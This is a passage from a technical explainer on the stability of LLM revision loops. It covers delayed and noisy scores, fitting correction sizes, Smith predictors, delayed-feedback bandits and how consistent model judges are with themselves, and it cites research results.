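The sum in brackets is a geometric series. Multiplying it by 1 − ρ cancels everything except 1 − ρ<sup>t</sup>, so the series equals (1 − ρ<sup>t</sup>)/(1 − ρ). As t grows, ρ<sup>t</sup> goes to zero, and the upper bound on the average error approaches s/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75 and s = 3, the average error ends no higher than 12.

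This bound applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it. But because V is never negative, at most half of the runs can be above 24 at any one late round. Otherwise the average would be above 12. The loop may also keep moving or cycle within the range.

The condition does not require derivatives, so it suits text better than the eigenvalue test, but it is hard to show that it holds. Wu and colleagues measured how much repeatedly revised abstracts changed from round to round. The change shrank to about 40% of its previous size each round, down to a floor of 0.0070. They took ρ to be 0.397 and calculated from the floor that s was about 0.0021. However, their formula gives only an upper limit on the step size, so the data show only that s is at least about 0.0021. The abstracts could also still drift slowly through small steps.

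### Measuring the response of a real loop

An engineer can estimate J by disturbing a loop and seeing what remains of the disturbance one round later.

1. Let the loop settle, then save its complete state.
2. Make many copies. Lengthen the draft by 10 words in half of them and shorten it by 10 in the rest.
3. Run one round. Divide the difference between the two groups' average lengths by 20 to get the response of length to length. Do the same for every other quantity of interest, such as missing words, to complete one column of J.
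4. Disturb each of the other quantities in turn to fill the remaining columns, then calculate the eigenvalues.
5. Run some copies for another round and compare the result with the prediction from J.

Suppose the lengthened drafts end up eight words longer on average than the shortened ones. The response is 8/20 = 0.4, so k is 0.6. If nothing else matters, a difference of 3.2 words should remain after two rounds. If much more remains, the response may depend on the size of the error, or something the engineer did not measure, such as an earlier draft in the model's input, may be carrying the error forward.

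The disturbance should be neither too large nor too small. In Jones's continuous loop, the error of the estimate fell with the square of the disturbance's size until, at about three millionths, the computer's rounding errors dominated. In text, the lower limit is much higher because wording varies randomly, and no edit can be smaller than one token. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) avoided the one-token minimum by disturbing a prompt's embeddings instead of its words, but the copies still moved apart in sudden jumps.

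Copies also separate without any disturbance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, for one coding agent, pairs of runs on the same task typically first differed at the fifth token. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference only to the 56th token. Comparing a disturbed copy with its twin word by word therefore reveals little, so the estimate has to come from averages over many copies.

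One can also estimate the response from existing variation. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had six models rephrase, take inspiration from or continue 20 texts for 50 rounds. They fitted straight lines predicting the final length, toxicity, positivity and reading difficulty from the starting values. A line with intercept I and slope m has a fixed point at I/(1 − m). All the slopes had absolute values below 1. Fixed points estimated from the first ten rounds agreed, by eye, with the texts at round 50.

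These slopes cover 50 rounds, so they are much smaller than the response per round. A slope of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of about 0.986 per round, or −0.986 if the loop alternates, because both factors give the same slope over an even number of rounds. A straight line also allows only one fixed point. With two Llama 3 models, the positivity scores gathered around two separate values, so the calculated fixed point may lie where few texts ended up.

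Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, fitted the change from one round to the next. Their models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed constraints while new instructions increasingly conflicted with them. The measure, D, was how far a model's probabilities for the next token differed from those of GPT-4.1. They fitted

D<sub>t+1</sub> − D<sub>t</sub> = a + bD<sub>t</sub>

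which gives a resting level of −a/b. Dongre and colleagues interpret any negative b as a force pulling the loop back to that level. But b is −k, so the loop settles only if b is between −2 and 0. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of the goal, they found b = −2.444, which would make errors alternate and grow by 44% per round. D did not grow like that, so the fitted line cannot be right. One possible reason is that the reminders came at turns 3 and 6, which changed the rules partway through.

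Three of their other five estimates were between −0.96 and −1.05. If each turn's D did not depend on the previous one, b would be −1, because the best prediction for the next turn would always be the overall average. These results are consistent with bounded drift but do not show that errors carry over between turns or that anything pulls them back.

### Where the linear model fails for text

Because text changes in whole tokens, a small disturbance usually has no effect on a model that always picks its most probable token. A disturbance just large enough to change one choice also changes everything after it. In Jones's calculation, the response is likewise close to zero at low temperatures, except near a tie between two tokens, where it becomes very large. At temperature zero, with a fixed prompt and a fixed amount of text fed back, the loop has finitely many states, so it must eventually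 repeat itself, though the cycle may be long.

Models may also ignore small errors, as one of the Qwen3 models tested by Jiang and colleagues did. Suppose a model ignores errors of up to 20 words and halves larger ones. At the target, k is zero and the eigenvalue is 1, so the linear test is inconclusive. The drift condition still applies, because the next error is never more than half the current one plus 10 words. The final error is therefore at most 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 words.

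If the model's input includes every earlier draft, the state grows each round, and a response measured in round 3 may not apply in round 30. Limiting the history to a fixed length and treating all of it as the state avoids this problem. Jones notes that ordinary generation, in which the context grows, is a different system from the token loop. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts that made its token loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones accounted for problem difficulty.

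The rules can change, for example when a company updates the model or the scoring instructions. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that if the response and any constant push change slowly enough, the loop follows a moving fixed point. It may lag behind that point. For example, if the target length rises by three words per round and k = 0.5, the summary eventually trails the target by six words.

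Fast changes can be worse. Suppose the summary loop alternates between the instruction described earlier and a second one that halves both errors but deletes one required word for every word it cuts. Each instruction has eigenvalues of 0.5, so the loop would settle under either one alone. Alternating between them makes the errors grow by about 46% every two rounds in the long run, because each instruction creates the errors that the other handles badly. Whether the alternating loop settles depends on the eigenvalues of the product of the two matrices.

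### A claim of unbounded growth

Ando (2025) argues in *When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* that once an agent feeds its own output back to itself and crosses a threshold, its internal complexity grows without limit. The proof assumes that whenever the context is larger than a threshold Γ, each new output contains more than Γ units of information, and that each update enlarges the context by at least δ times the information in that output, where δ is a positive constant. Every round therefore adds at least δΓ, and n rounds add at least nδΓ.

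The arithmetic is correct, but the growth comes from the assumptions, which require the context to get larger by at least a fixed amount every round. This is roughly the reverse of the drift condition. An agent that replaces, summarizes or deletes old text does not satisfy these assumptions. The proof also does not connect a larger context to better performance.

Ando also proves that a loop with a fixed context window stays within that window, and that a loop whose model always returns the same text settles. By another of the theorems, a loop with random output has no fixed point, but such a loop can still be stable. In Ando's example, the state is a random bit that the loop replaces each round, so it never settles on one value but always stays in the set {0, 1}.

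The experiment counted the tokens Llama 3 8B added to its own context over ten rounds, which came to about 22 per round at temperature 1 and fewer than two at temperature 0. Any loop that adds text and never removes it will grow in this sense. Ando's simulation does not demonstrate runaway growth either. Growth is supposed to start once the state exceeds 10, but until then each update sets the state to 0 or 1, so growth never starts. Evidence for the larger claim would have to show that something other than length, such as success on new tasks, keeps rising as the agent reads its own output.

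## Choosing the correction size when the score arrives late

With prompt scores, a loop settles for any correction size between 0 and 2. If each score arrives d rounds late and the loop applies it to the current state anyway, the error follows

x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − k·x<sub>t−d</sub>

Take k = 0.5, and let 1 stand for an error that has lasted long enough for the late scores to report it. With no delay, the error halves each round. With d = 3 it runs

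1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −1.25, −1.25, −1, −0.5, 0.125, 0.75, 1.25, 1.5

and each swing is about a fifth larger than the last. The loop reaches its target in round 2, but the scores it receives then still describe the original error. Its first four updates all respond to that one error, and each removes half of it, so together they remove twice as much as they should. The loop then makes the same mistake in the other direction.

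### Two limits on the correction size

Between the values of k that settle and those that don't, there is one at which the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. To find it, suppose the error is x<sub>t</sub> = cos(ωt), where ω is the angle the swing covers in one round. From one round to the next, the error changes by

cos(ω(t + 1)) − cos(ωt) = −2·sin(ω/2)·sin(ω(t + ½))

The loop's rule says that this change is −k·cos(ω(t − d)). The two expressions have the same size if k = 2·sin(ω/2). They also have to line up in time. A sine runs a quarter of a swing, or π/2, behind a cosine, and the two expressions are d + ½ rounds apart, so ω(d + ½) = π/2. This gives ω = π/(2d + 1), and therefore

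k = 2·sin(π/(2(2d + 1)))

A full swing is an angle of 2π, so it takes 4d + 2 rounds. Faster swings of constant size are also possible, but they need a larger k. The late word count described earlier has k = 1 and d = 1, which is exactly at this limit, so its six-round cycle never grew or died away.

A loop below the limit may still pass its target several times before it settles. To converge without overshooting, the error must eventually shrink by some constant factor z each round. Substituting x<sub>t</sub> = z<sup>t</sup> into the loop's rule gives k = z<sup>d</sup>(1 − z). The right-hand side is largest when z = d/(d + 1), where it equals

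k = d<sup>d</sup>/(d + 1)<sup>d+1</sup>

For any larger k no such z exists, so the error keeps crossing zero. This value of k also gives the fastest convergence in the long run. A smaller k corrects more slowly, and a larger one produces swings that take longer to die out.

| Delay d | Stability limit on k | Rounds per swing at that limit | Largest k without overshoot | Share of the error left after each round at that k, in the long run |
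|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 | 0.105 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 | 0.035 | 0.91 |

With any delay, the no-overshoot limit is about a quarter of the stability limit.

The stability limit comes from population biology, where Levin and May published it in *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976). Kuruklis (1994), in *The asymptotic stability of x<sub>n+1</sub> − ax<sub>n</sub> + bx<sub>n−k</sub> = 0*, extended the analysis to loops that carry forward only part of their error. (In that title, k is the delay.) Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, rederived the limit for neural network training that uses out-of-date weights. They simulated the loop with a correction size of k = 0.2, and the error grew quickly at a delay of 10, where the limit is 0.149.

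Chatzarakis, Philos and Stavroulakis (2008) credit Erbe and Zhang with proving in 1989 that the error must keep crossing zero if the correction size k stays above the no-overshoot limit. Ladas, Philos and Sficas showed in *Sharp conditions for the oscillation of delay difference equations* that, when the correction size varies from round to round, the error still keeps crossing zero if the average of the last d correction sizes stays above the limit. Ladas later conjectured the converse, that a loop can avoid these crossings if the average stays at or below the limit. According to *A Survey on the Oscillation of Solutions of First Order Delay Difference Equations*, Yu, Zhang and Wang found a counterexample in 1994. An engineer should therefore keep every correction size below the limit, not just the average.

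The no-overshoot limit also works if the delay varies, provided d is the longest delay. Suppose the error starts out constant and has never lost more than 1/(d + 1) of its size in one round. Then an error from up to d rounds ago is at most ((d + 1)/d)<sup>d</sup> times the current one. Multiplying this by the no-overshoot limit gives 1/(d + 1). The next correction therefore can't remove more than that share either, so the error keeps shrinking without changing sign.

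### Errors that interact or fade

Delay makes a loop more sensitive to side effects. Suppose that cutting words makes a text less formal, while making it less formal adds words. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x<sub>n+1</sub> − x<sub>n</sub> + Ax<sub>n−k</sub> = 0*, worked out the limit for two errors that affect each other in opposite directions like this. Let k be the overall size of the change per unit of error, and θ the angle between the change the loop asked for and the one it got. The limit becomes

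k = 2·sin((π/2 − |θ|)/(2d + 1))

At 45 degrees, the other quality changes as much as the one the loop was trying to correct, and the limit for d = 3 halves to 0.224. At 90 degrees, no correction size works. A one-way side effect is less serious because each correction size only has to meet the ordinary limit. This is the case, for example, if restoring missing words lengthens a summary but cutting words doesn't remove required ones.

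An error that fades by itself makes delay less dangerous. Suppose that only a fraction a of the error survives from one round to the next, perhaps because old text drops out of a limited memory, and the loop also makes its late correction:

x<sub>t+1</sub> = a·x<sub>t</sub> − k·x<sub>t−d</sub>

*Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) cites Cohn's result that this loop is stable at every delay if |a| + |k| is below 1. With a = 0.7, a correction size of k = 0.2 keeps the loop stable however late the scores arrive. The loop in the table has a = 1 because its errors persist until it corrects them, so no correction size meets this condition.

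When several errors both fade and interact, the reliable method is to treat the last d + 1 sets of errors as a single state and apply the eigenvalue test to the matrix that updates all of them together. Checking the fading and the corrections separately isn't enough. Kipnis and Komissarova give two loops with identical late corrections, where the matrices that carry the errors forward have the same eigenvalues, 0.8 and −0.5, but only one of the loops settles.

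### Ways to allow for the delay

The simplest remedy is to use smaller corrections, although this slows convergence. To choose the size, an engineer needs to know only the longest delay and roughly how strongly the loop responds.

Another option is to make one correction and then wait until a score shows its effect. The loop then corrects once every d + 1 rounds, each time using an up-to-date score, so any k between 0 and 2 works again. Making each round longer has a similar effect because it reduces d.

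If the loop saves its earlier drafts, it can instead apply each correction to the draft that was scored. When a score arrives for the draft from three rounds ago, the model revises that draft, not the latest one. The error then follows x<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − k)·x<sub>t−d</sub>. In effect, this is d + 1 separate loops run in turn, each with no delay. This method converges no faster than waiting for each score before making the next correction, but it produces several independent drafts to choose from.

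The fastest remedy is to subtract from the reported error any corrections the loop has made that the score doesn't yet reflect. Control engineers call this a Smith predictor. Suppose an editor reports that the draft from three rounds ago was 40 words too long, and the log shows that the loop has since cut 20, 10 and 5 words. The current draft should be 5 words too long, so the loop corrects for 5 words, not 40.

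If u<sub>t</sub> is the correction issued in round t, the estimate of the current error is

x̂<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t−d</sub> − (u<sub>t−d</sub> + … + u<sub>t−1</sub>)

If every correction had exactly its expected effect, x̂<sub>t</sub> equals x<sub>t</sub>. The next correction is then u<sub>t</sub> = k·x̂<sub>t</sub> = k·x<sub>t</sub>, which gives x<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − k)·x<sub>t</sub>. This is the same equation as for the loop without delay, so the delay no longer affects stability. A new disturbance still goes unnoticed for d rounds, because it can't be predicted from the log.

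The table compares the remedies for d = 3 when every correction works as expected.

| Method | k | Rounds until the error stays below 1% of its starting size |
|---|---|---|
| Correct every round and ignore the delay | 0.5 | Never |
| Correct every round by a smaller amount | 0.105 | 23 |
| Wait for each correction to show | 0.5 | 25 |
| Correct the version that was scored | 0.5 | 25 |
| Subtract corrections not yet observed | 0.5 | 7 |

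### When the prediction is wrong

The Smith predictor relies on knowing what each correction does, and language models often change a text by more or less than the instruction asks. Suppose the true effect of each correction is g times the expected effect. The state then follows x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − g·u<sub>t</sub>, while the log still subtracts u<sub>t</sub>. Taking the estimates for two successive rounds and subtracting one from the other gives a rule for the corrections:

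u<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − k)·u<sub>t</sub> + k(1 − g)·u<sub>t−d</sub>

If g = 1, the late term disappears. Otherwise it remains, but by Cohn's condition the loop is still stable at any delay if |1 − k| + k·|1 − g| is below 1. For k up to 1, this simplifies to g between 0 and 2, so the loop will settle even if the corrections are almost twice as strong as expected, or much weaker.

The error won't settle as smoothly, though. With k = 0.5, d = 3 and corrections 50% stronger than expected, it runs 1, 0.25, −0.13, −0.31, −0.41, −0.27, −0.10, 0.03 and then dies away after smaller swings. With corrections half as strong as expected, the error doesn't overshoot, but it eventually shrinks by only about 13% per round. With these values of k and d, the loop becomes unstable once corrections are about 2.4 times as strong as expected.

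Getting the delay wrong can be worse. If k = 1 and the log subtracts the corrections from even one round too many or too few, the loop never settles, because the sizes of its eigenvalues multiply to exactly 1 and so can't all be below 1. A smaller k allows for some mistakes in the delay. With k = 0.5, a true delay of three rounds and an assumed delay of two, the error still shrinks by about 12% per round in the long run. Each score should include the number of the round it describes, so that the loop subtracts the right corrections.

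A Smith predictor can increase the final error when the model adds words every round. With k = 0.5, the loop whose model adds a five-word closing phrase each round settles 10 words over the limit even when scores are late, as long as it is stable. But a Smith predictor that records only the requested cuts does not account for the phrases added in the last d rounds. If the model adds f words per round, the summary then settles f/k + d·f words over the limit, which is 25 words in this example when d = 3.

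The log should therefore record the actual change where possible. This is easy for length, since a program can count the words in each draft, but that count also makes a late report on length mostly unnecessary. Recording the change is harder for something like user satisfaction, where the late score is the only measurement. An engineer then has to estimate each correction's effect from past rounds and should keep k well below 1.

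### When delay only slows learning

Much of machine learning theory treats delay as a minor problem. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro, 2018) studies the same kind of loop in gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Each round computes a gradient, which shows how the error changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. For one weight with a bowl-shaped error curve, k is the learning rate multiplied by the curvature of the bowl.

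They proved that delayed gradient descent converges on bowl-shaped problems with any number of weights, provided that k is at most 1/(20(d + 1)) in the most sharply curved direction. At a delay of 10, that bound is 0.0045. The no-overshoot limit is nearly eight times as large, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the swings described above. It covers only loops whose engineers have already reduced k to allow for the delay.

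Even then, if the gradients are exact, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the delay, so the method is no better than taking one step and waiting for the next gradient. Arjevani and colleagues also proved that every method that builds its steps only from the gradients it has received has this proportional slowdown on at least one such problem. The Smith predictor can avoid the slowdown because it also uses how much each correction changes the error, which nobody knows exactly for a model with billions of weights.

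When the gradients are noisy, the average error after n rounds is at most about the sum of two terms. One comes from the noise and falls in proportion to 1/n, whatever the delay. The other comes from the starting error and depends on the delay, but falls exponentially. In a long enough run only the noise term matters, so the delay adds almost no error. The delay is still as harmful in itself, but the loop already has to take small steps because of the noise. The bounds are essentially the same as those for a loop that waits, collects several noisy gradients at the same weights and averages them.

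Delay can do even less harm when a loop chooses among fixed options, such as ten prompts for the same task. In this setting, called a bandit problem, the learner tries options, observes their rewards and gradually favours the best. Its *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always using the best option. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay adds a limited amount to the regret if each option's rewards vary randomly around a fixed average. One of the paper's methods keeps a separate queue of late scores for each option. An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses an option and takes a score from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the system keeps using the option until a score arrives.

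Suppose one prompt succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and scores arrive at most 50 rounds late. The extra regret from the delay is at most 0.1 × 50, or five successes, however long the run lasts, which is negligible over a million rounds.

Delay increases regret more when the rewards can change in any way from round to round. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learner, each of which waits for the score of its last choice before making another. A constant delay of d rounds requires d + 1 copies, so each learns from only a fraction of the rounds. If the regret of a single undelayed learner grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as is typical, the delay multiplies the bound on regret by √(d + 1), so a delay of three rounds doubles it. Joulani and colleagues note that a multiplicative increase has been proven unavoidable only for learners that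 see what every option would have earned, not just the one they chose.

Delay doesn't destabilize the fixed-average case because a late score is still valid when it arrives. A prompt that succeeded 60% of the time three rounds ago still does, so the score belongs in that prompt's average. In the summary loop, the late score is for a draft that the loop has since changed, and applying it to the new draft repeats a correction. A loop that rewrites its prompt each round in response to late scores is more like the summary loop than a bandit, even though its state is a prompt.

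An engineer can expect delay to slow a loop without destabilizing it if old scores still apply to the choices the loop has yet to make, or if the correction size shrinks as the delay grows. Errors that fade over time also help, provided the corrections are small enough. Delay can make the loop unstable if errors persist and the loop applies full-sized corrections to a state that has since changed.

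### Crediting the score to the right output

Even fixed options are safe only if each late score is credited to the option that produced it. Suppose the loop alternates between the 60% prompt and the 50% prompt, scores arrive one round late, and the software credits each score to whichever prompt is in use at the time. Each prompt's record then fills with the other's results, so the worse prompt looks better. Collecting more scores strengthens the apparent evidence for the wrong choice, because the misattribution acts as a scoring bias even though the scores themselves are accurate.

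Sometimes nobody can tell which output earned a score. A company may see only the total number of sales each day, while customers respond to messages sent on several earlier days. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem. In each round, the learner receives only the sum of the rewards that arrive, with no record of which outputs earned them.

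Their algorithm uses one option for a long block of rounds before switching, so that most of the rewards arriving during the block come from that option. If the average delay is 50 rounds and each reward is between 0 and 1, rewards that arrive in the wrong block shift the option's expected average by at most 0.05 when blocks last 1,000 rounds. After trying every remaining option, the algorithm drops any whose average is below the best by more than a permitted gap. It then halves the gap and repeats the comparison with longer blocks. Some versions also discard the rewards that arrive during a stretch between comparisons, because late rewards from a dropped option could contaminate the next one.

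The learner needs to know the average delay, or an upper limit on it, to choose the block length. With that information, its worst-case regret grows at nearly the same rate as when every score carries a label. If the longest delay also has a known limit that isn't too large, the two rates match. In simulations with success rates of 50% and 60% over 250,000 rounds, regret without labels was higher than that of Joulani and colleagues' queue method, which uses them, but the ratio between the two settled at a constant.

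In bandit problems, using long blocks corresponds to waiting between corrections, and it works only if the options stay the same throughout. A loop that produces a new draft or a new set of weights every round would have to stop updating while it collected scores. It is usually easier to give each output an identifier and store that identifier with the version of the state that produced the output. The loop can then match a late score to the right output and state version. The identifiers also show which corrections a Smith predictor should subtract.

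## Allowing for random error in the score

A score that arrives on time and belongs to the right output can still contain random error. The loop settles around its target anyway, but each wrong score causes an unnecessary correction, so the state never stops moving.

The formulas in this section come from a simple model in which the loop corrects one quantity, k is constant unless stated otherwise, and the scoring errors are independent from round to round. The error in round t's score is e<sub>t</sub>, and its variance (its average square) is σ². The standard deviation, σ, is roughly the typical size of the error.

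### How much noise stays in the loop

With no delay, the loop corrects for x<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub> instead of x<sub>t</sub>, so

x<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − k)·x<sub>t</sub> − k·e<sub>t</sub>

In the long run, the variance of x is the same from one round to the next. Call it V. Because e<sub>t</sub> is independent of x<sub>t</sub>, the variances of the two terms add:

V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives V = kσ²/(2 − k)

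This is the loop's lasting variance. Further rounds do not reduce it.

If scores arrive one round late, the rule becomes

x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − k(x<sub>t−1</sub> + e<sub>t−1</sub>)

Let C be the average product of successive errors, x<sub>t+1</sub>·x<sub>t</sub>. Multiplying the rule by x<sub>t</sub> and averaging gives C = V − kC, because e<sub>t−1</sub> has not yet affected x<sub>t</sub>. So C = V/(1 + k). Squaring the rule and averaging gives

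V = V + k²V − 2kC + k²σ²

and substituting for C gives

V = k(1 + k)σ²/((1 − k)(2 + k))

The last two columns of the table show the typical distance from the target if the scorer's typical error is 10 words.

| k | V, no delay | V, one round late | Words off target, no delay | Words off target, one round late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05σ² | 0.06σ² | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.14σ² | 0.19σ² | 3.8 | 4.3 |
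| 0.5 | 0.33σ² | 0.60σ² | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.82σ² | 5.9σ² | 9.0 | 24.3 |

With a one-round delay, k = 0.9 is just below the stability limit of 1, and the loop's typical error is more than twice the scorer's. A disturbance swings back and forth about every six rounds and shrinks by only 5% per round, so each random error starts a new swing long before the earlier ones have died out. An engineer would see an irregular six-round cycle in the log. To find out whether noise is the cause, the engineer can score each output four times and use the average. Averaging halves the swings if they come from noise, but it does not halve a true cycle.

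### Scoring one output several times, or averaging over rounds

If the errors are independent, the average of n scores for the same output has variance σ²/n, so the lasting variance also falls by a factor of n. This takes n times as many scoring calls, but they can run at the same time and add no delay.

Averaging the scores from the last n rounds needs no extra calls, but most of those scores describe earlier drafts. If s<sub>t</sub> is the score in round t, the loop is now

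x<sub>t+1</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − (k/n)(s<sub>t</sub> + s<sub>t−1</sub> + … + s<sub>t−n+1</sub>)

The method used earlier for late scores also gives the stability limit here. Suppose the error swings forever as x<sub>t</sub> = cos(ωt). The sum of its last n values is

(sin(nω/2)/sin(ω/2))·cos(ω(t − (n − 1)/2))

and the change to the next round is −2·sin(ω/2)·sin(ω(t + ½)). These expressions are n/2 rounds apart, which must be a quarter of a swing, so ω = π/n. Then sin(nω/2) = 1, and the sizes match if

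k = 2n·sin²(π/(2n))

*A Note on Asymptotic Stability Conditions for Delay Difference Equations* (Kaewong, Lenbury and Niamsup, 2005) quotes a theorem by Ogita, Matsunaga and Hara that gives the limit when the scores are also late. With a one-round delay, averaging three rounds lowers the limit from 1 to 0.71.

The next table compares the two methods at k = 0.5 with no delay.

| n | V, scoring each output n times | V, averaging the last n rounds | Limit on k when averaging rounds |
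|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33σ² | 0.33σ² | 2 |
| 2 | 0.17σ² | 0.33σ² | 2 |
| 3 | 0.11σ² | 0.36σ² | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.07σ² | 0.48σ² | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.03σ² | Grows without limit | 0.49 |

Averaging the score over n rounds does not reduce the lasting variance. The loop still responds to each scoring error with corrections that total k times the error, but it spreads them over n rounds, and the added lag makes the response less stable. A running average is still useful on a chart if the loop doesn't act on it.

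A smaller k reduces the noise without extra calls per round. With one score per round and k = 0.125, the lasting variance is 0.07σ², the same as with five scores per round and k = 0.5. Bringing the starting error below 1% takes 35 rounds with the smaller k and seven with the larger. Both methods use 35 scoring calls, but repeated scoring needs only seven new drafts, so it is the better choice when writing a draft costs more than scoring one.

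### Shrinking the corrections

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, showed that a loop can eliminate the lasting variance by making its corrections smaller as it goes on. They considered an experimenter who sets some level, observes a noisy response, and wants to find the level at which the average response has a given value. In the simple loop, their method amounts to using k = 1/t in round t. Working through the first few rounds shows that

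x<sub>t+1</sub> = −(e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub> + … + e<sub>t</sub>)/t

The remaining error is just the average of all the scoring errors so far, with variance σ²/t.

The corrections must shrink slowly enough for the loop to reach its target. With k = 1/t, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the loop can reach a target at any distance. If k instead halved every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), 29% of the starting error would remain forever. The corrections must also shrink quickly enough to limit the noise, because the noise each one adds depends on the square of k. For k = 1/t, the squares add up to only about 1.64.

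The method also works when the scorer gives only a yes or no. Robbins and Monro's example is an experiment that shows only whether a subject responded at a given level. A summary loop could cut a set number of words when a judge calls the draft too long and add that number when it doesn't, using a smaller number each round. The draft would approach the length that the judge calls too long half the time.

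Shrinking corrections fail if the target moves, because the loop gives old scores as much weight as new ones. In the earlier example, where the target length rises by three words per round, a loop with k = 0.5 trails the target by six words. With k = 1/t, it trails by half the distance the target has moved since the start, or about 150 words after 100 rounds.

*PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* describes prompt-editing loops that tracked a moving target while 10% of the feedback was false. In one task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tracked a hidden number that rose and fell smoothly over 120 rounds. Its typical error was 19.4 if the prompt never changed and 19.7 if an editor model rewrote it every 15 rounds. Calling the editor after every reported error reduced the typical error to 7.1, with 110 calls. Another version kept a running total of errors, with older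 ones given less weight, and called the editor only when the total passed a threshold. Its typical error was 6.8, with 53 calls. That difference in error is well within the spread across five runs, so waiting for more evidence roughly halved the number of calls without clearly improving accuracy. Both versions showed the editor up to eight recent examples, which may have limited the harm from any one false report.

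A *Kalman filter* calculates how large the corrections should be when the scores are noisy and the target moves. It keeps an estimate of the error and of that estimate's variance, P. When a score arrives, the filter moves the estimate a fraction P/(P + σ²) of the way towards it, where σ² is the variance of the scoring error. The fraction is therefore larger when the estimate is uncertain and smaller when the scores are noisy. If the target never moves and the filter starts with no information, the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in Robbins and Monro's method. If the target moves randomly with variance q per round, the fraction settles at the k that satisfies k²σ² = q(1 − k). For example, if the scorer is typically off by 10 words and the target typically moves 2.2 words per round (q = 5), the best k is 0.2, which leaves a typical error of 5 words. With k = 0.5 the error would be 6.3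 words, and with k = 0.05 it would be 7.3. The same calculation applies if the target stays still but random wording changes the draft's length by the same amount each round. The filter assumes that scoring errors average to zero, so it can't correct a biased scorer.

### Scores that seem to alternate

An engineer might check for overcorrection by seeing whether high scores tend to follow low ones. In a settled loop with noisy scores, this check is misleading. With no delay, s<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>, and the averages are

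- s<sub>t+1</sub>·s<sub>t</sub>: (1 − k)V − kσ² = −kσ²/(2 − k)
- s<sub>t</sub>²: V + σ² = 2σ²/(2 − k)

The correlation between successive scores is their covariance divided by the variance of the scores, which is −k/2. It is negative for every k at which the loop is stable, whether or not the loop overcorrects, because when a score is too high by chance, the loop cuts too much and the next score tends to be low.

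At k = 0.5, the correlation is −0.25, although half of any real error remains in the next round with the same sign. An engineer who mistook −0.25 for the true response, 1 − k, would conclude that k was 1.25 and reduce it unnecessarily.

The solution is to score each output a second time and keep that score out of the loop. Let r<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> + f<sub>t</sub>, where f<sub>t</sub> is independent of all the other errors. The loop never responds to f<sub>t</sub>, so the averages are now

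- r<sub>t+1</sub>·r<sub>t</sub>: (1 − k)V
- r<sub>t</sub>·s<sub>t</sub>: V

Once each score's long-run average is subtracted, dividing the first quantity by the second gives 1 − k, the true response. If both scores are equally noisy, half the average squared difference between them also gives σ².

This takes a lot of data. At k = 0.5, successive withheld scores have a correlation of only 0.125, and distinguishing that from zero takes about 250 rounds. Those rounds can come from several copies of the loop. Deliberately disturbing some copies, as described earlier, is usually quicker.

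*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used a second score in a similar way when 12 models graded school essays. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of one set of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. But noise in the human scores could have produced this pattern, because the top group includes essays that a person happened to overrate. For another collection, which had two human scores per essay, Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first score and compared the models with the second. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

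### How much model judges disagree with themselves

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rate the same answers 50 times at temperature 1. On a scale of 1 to 10, the standard deviation of repeated ratings was about 0.6. Suppose a loop used such a judge to steer a text towards a formality rating of 7, with k = 0.5 and no delay. This noise alone would typically leave the text 0.35 points from the target, or 0.17 if the loop averaged four scores for each draft.

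The same judges also chose between two good answers, which appeared in random order. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the judge's own majority choice. The majority choice among 11 matched the majority choice among all 50 about 95% of the time. For the less consistent half of the questions, reaching even 90% agreement took 15 choices.

Judges are more consistent at lower temperatures. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the standard deviation of one judge's repeated scores was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. But temperature zero doesn't always remove the noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at that setting on Google's cloud platform. Two runs disagreed on as few as 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and as many as 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

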